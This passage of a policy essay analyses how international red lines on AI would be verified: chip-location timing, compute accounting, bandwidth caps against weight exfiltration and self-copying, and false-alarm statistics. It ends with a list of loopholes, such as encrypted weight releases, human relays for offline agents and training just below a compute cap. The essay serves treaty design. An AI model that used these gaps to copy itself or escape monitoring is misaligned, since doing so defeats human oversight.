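Politicians can also use doubt to defeat an agreement they dislike for other reasons. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that opponents of significant arms control tried to block or minimise cooperation by making acceptable verification harder to design. Daley gives the example of muffling a nuclear test in a large cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban could assume ideal conditions for cheating and reject the ban if any possibility of it remained. Daley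 expects a cycle in AI talks, in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and critics use that doubt to demand more access.

Verification in past treaties has depended on politics at least as much as on danger. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill millions, scored about 19. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, but the gap between START and the Biological Weapons Convention is large. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access to systems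 and training data.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make an agreement possible, and that states that had expected deception may then accept intensive verification.

A line based on discrete acts narrows these arguments but doesn't end them. Opponents of a limit on publishing weights could demand proof that no company had privately given its weights to an ally, and nobody could provide that proof.

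### The means of checking

Public traces, such as a published model or payments on a cryptocurrency ledger, are the easiest evidence to collect. They show little of what happens inside a laboratory or an army, so states would need other methods there.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods of verification. With existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. A server could also check a chip's location by timing its reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine reply in its place.

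A data centre could show what its chips are doing by keeping records of how they are used. Suppose it runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors confirm that 280,000 chip-days were used to answer customers' questions, only 20,000 remain, too few for a secret training run that needs 100,000. Inspectors could test the records by re-running a sample of the work, but they would need a computing facility that both governments trusted with their secrets. This method suits a rule that a person must approve each large training run, because inspectors could match each run to a filed approval.

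Hardware could also slow some breaches. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the chips within a group fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside, enough to send text but not to train a model jointly with other groups. The same restriction would hinder leaks and self-copying. A connection of one megabit per second could carry tens of thousands of words a second, but Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take more than eight months to pass through it.

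Internet access, money and self-copying are harder to monitor because they concern models in use, and inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart propose securing the weights so they cannot leave a data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This could work for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

If a government or company removes people from a decision, the best witnesses are probably the people who used to make it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and Scher and colleagues would use both to enforce their proposed ban on dangerous AI research. Whistleblowers who may lose a job at a company may go to prison if they work at a nuclear command post, so fewer will come forward where the secrets matter most. Spies can also reach some places that are closed to inspectors.

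Most of the technical methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The table shows what different observers could learn using means that already exist or need little development.

| Act | The public | A rival state | An inspector with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The file itself, within hours | The same, and perhaps some private transfers | Who else received the weights, if the company kept records |
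| Giving open internet access | What a product can do, on release | Unusual traffic, but seldom who or what sent it | Network settings and logs, on the day of a visit |
| Giving control of money | Transfers on a public ledger, within minutes but without names | Little about foreign bank accounts | Who can stop a payment, on the day of a visit |
| Copying without approval | Nothing until a victim or company reports it | Copies on its own networks, perhaps after days | Running copies and approval records, on machines it knows to check |
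| Letting machines decide to use force | Usually nothing, or a leak years later | What its spies learn | The current software, but not what replaces it after the visit |
| Removing people from AI research | What companies disclose, often months later | The size of data centres, but not who directs the work | Who approved a training run, and on what evidence |

### The comparison with training compute

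Training compute has a much larger physical footprint than most of these acts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, so satellite images may show one well before it trains anything. By contrast, an operator can connect an agent to the internet in seconds, with no visible construction.

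Compute is only a loose measure of danger. Better algorithms and data get more from the same amount of compute, and Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer over each question, without a new training run. Developers can also spread one run across many smaller sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

Monitoring an early stage also does not reveal later ones. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, warned that inspectors monitored Iran's uranium enrichment but not the further year or two of work on a missile-ready weapon. Similarly, compute monitoring could show that a company had trained a large model, but not that it had later given the model a bank account.

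Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. To prevent harm from most of the acts, a monitor would have to detect preparations or respond very quickly. Compute monitoring at least offers a chance of stopping a run before it finishes.

### What an alarm proves

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss a breach but never report one that did not happen. Real monitors make both mistakes, and false alarms matter most when breaches are rare.

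Imagine 1,000 inspections of a rival, with a breach in 5% of them. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of breaches and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases without one. It will raise 45 true alarms from the 50 breaches and, on average, 47.5 false ones from the other 950 cases. The chance that an alarm means a breach is

45 / (45 + 47.5) = 49%.

With 90% detection, a government that retaliated after every alarm would be wrong slightly more than half the time. If the monitor detected only 10% of breaches, it would raise 5 true alarms and the same 47.5 false ones, so less than 10% of alarms would mean a breach. Silence would also be almost no evidence of compliance, since it would lower the chance of a breach only from 5% to about 4.7%, compared with about 0.6% at 90% detection.

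Published weights are much better evidence because an investigator can download the file. If that cut false alarms to 0.1%, about 98% of alarms would be real breaches. Suspicious network traffic or a busy data centre is closer to the case where an alarm has a 49% chance of being a real breach. A second alarm from an independent source would raise that chance to about 94%, so combining methods that fail for different reasons is worthwhile.

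Repeated checks also raise false alarms about states that keep the agreement. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, a compliant state checked every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The parties would therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before treating it as a breach.

The result also depends on what each government believed beforehand. After an alarm from the better monitor, an official who thought the chance of a breach was 1% should raise that estimate to about 15%, while a colleague who started at 30% should raise it to about 89%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. According to a study of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states also tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes they already hold. That tendency would push the two officials further apart.

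### Advancing through the gaps in a line

A state that can find a way around a rule does not have to break it secretly. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states make gains by fait accompli, in which a state takes something before its rival can stop it, and the rival must then accept the loss or escalate. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

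One of Altman's cases is the Berlin blockade. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers flew in supplies, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft. Each side looked for a move that did not cross the other's line.

Altman argues that red lines invite a series of small gains when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. *Salami Tactics* (2021) adds that this approach is more attractive when retaliation would be costly and reversal is unlikely. Both conditions would hold for published weights, because few governments would go to war over them and no one can recall them.

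The theory assumes that states hesitate to use force. A review in South Asian Voices argues that it fails for India and Pakistan because neither hesitates to use force when an opportunity arises. The theory probably applies better to the United States and China, since both have strong reasons to avoid a war over AI.

Each of the proposed lines leaves a gap that a determined company or government could use:

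- **Publishing weights:** A developer posts an encrypted copy of the weights, which nobody can use. Months later someone anonymously posts the short key that unlocks it.
- **Internet access:** A laboratory keeps its agent offline but pays a clerk to send every message the agent writes, without reading any.
- **Money:** A company gives its agent prepaid computing credit, which the agent can trade for other services although it never holds a dollar.
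- **Self-copying:** An app's terms of service permit copies on every customer's computer, so the owners have technically approved.
- **Use of force:** An army replaces approval with a veto. The weapon fires unless an officer objects within ten seconds, and a later update makes it three.
- **AI research:** A laboratory needs approval for large training runs, so it spends most of its computing power having existing models write practice problems and solutions. It then trains on the results in a run just below the limit.

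Negotiators could close any one of these gaps by adding a clause, but each clause would make the line a little less simple. They would also have to add it before any state used the gap, or else persuade that state to give up what it had gained.

### The acts compared

The table scores each act on the five questions introduced at the start. A score of 2 favours a bright line, 1 is mixed and 0 counts against one. A high score on the fourth question means that people can reverse the act, and a high score on the fifth means that they cannot easily approach it in small steps. The use of force has two rows because nuclear launch and battlefield targeting differ so much, and the last row covers a cap on training compute for comparison. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a single weakness can ruin an otherwise strong line.

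| Act | Yes-or-no? | Difference in kind? | Who can see it, and when? | Can it be undone? | Hard to approach in small steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | 2: Anyone can test whether the file is open to download. | 2: The developer can no longer withdraw the model. | 2: The public can see an open release within hours. | 0: Strangers keep their copies. | 1: Developers can widen a licence gradually, but an open download is still a distinct event. |
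| Giving open internet access | 0: Access ranges from reading approved sites to acting without review. | 1: A fully isolated system sends nothing out, but millions of people already use connected ones. | 1: Rivals can try public products but cannot see laboratory systems. | 1: An operator can cut the connection but cannot recall what the system sent. | 0: An operator can add one site or permission at a time. |
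| Giving control of money | 1: "Control" is vague, but whether a named person can block a payment is fairly clear. | 1: Payments that nobody can stop are unusual, but automated payments are not. | 1: Public ledgers show transfers but not whether a program made them. | 1: An owner can usually cancel a card but may not recover the money. | 0: A company can raise a spending limit a little every month. |
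| Copying without approval | 2: A separate copy is either running or not, and the required people either approved it or did not. | 2: Switching off the original no longer stops the system. | 1: The owners of the machines may notice, but a foreign government seldom would. | 1: People can stop a few copies but may never find them all. | 1: One approval can cover ten copies and later a thousand. |
| Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons | 2: Either a person gives the order or a machine does. | 2: People recognise the difference without learning a convention. | 0: The Soviet Perimeter system ran for about eight years before an outsider described it publicly. | 1: A government can restore human control but cannot recall a missile. | 1: Machines can take over warning and assessment while a person still gives the order. |
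| Letting weapons choose battlefield targets | 0: An operator may choose one target, a type of target or an area to search. | 1: Many people object to machines choosing whom to kill, but ship defences have long fired by themselves. | 0: The difference may be one software setting. | 1: A commander can restore approval but cannot reverse a strike. | 0: Each update can give the software a little more of the search. |
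| Removing people from AI research | 1: "Fully automated" is vague, but approval of a large training run is not. | 1: Research could continue with nobody understanding it, but it speeds up well before that point. | 0: Outsiders depend on what companies and their evaluators disclose. | 1: A company can bring its researchers back, but they may not understand what the AI has built. | 0: Companies are already handing over the work task by task. |
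| Exceeding a cap on training compute | 1: The rule is a number, but the parties must agree on how to count divided runs. | 0: Nothing changes in the model at the chosen figure. | 1: Large data centres are visible, but what their chips are doing is not. | 1: A developer can delete the model if nobody has copied it. | 0: A developer can train just below the cap and improve the model afterwards. |
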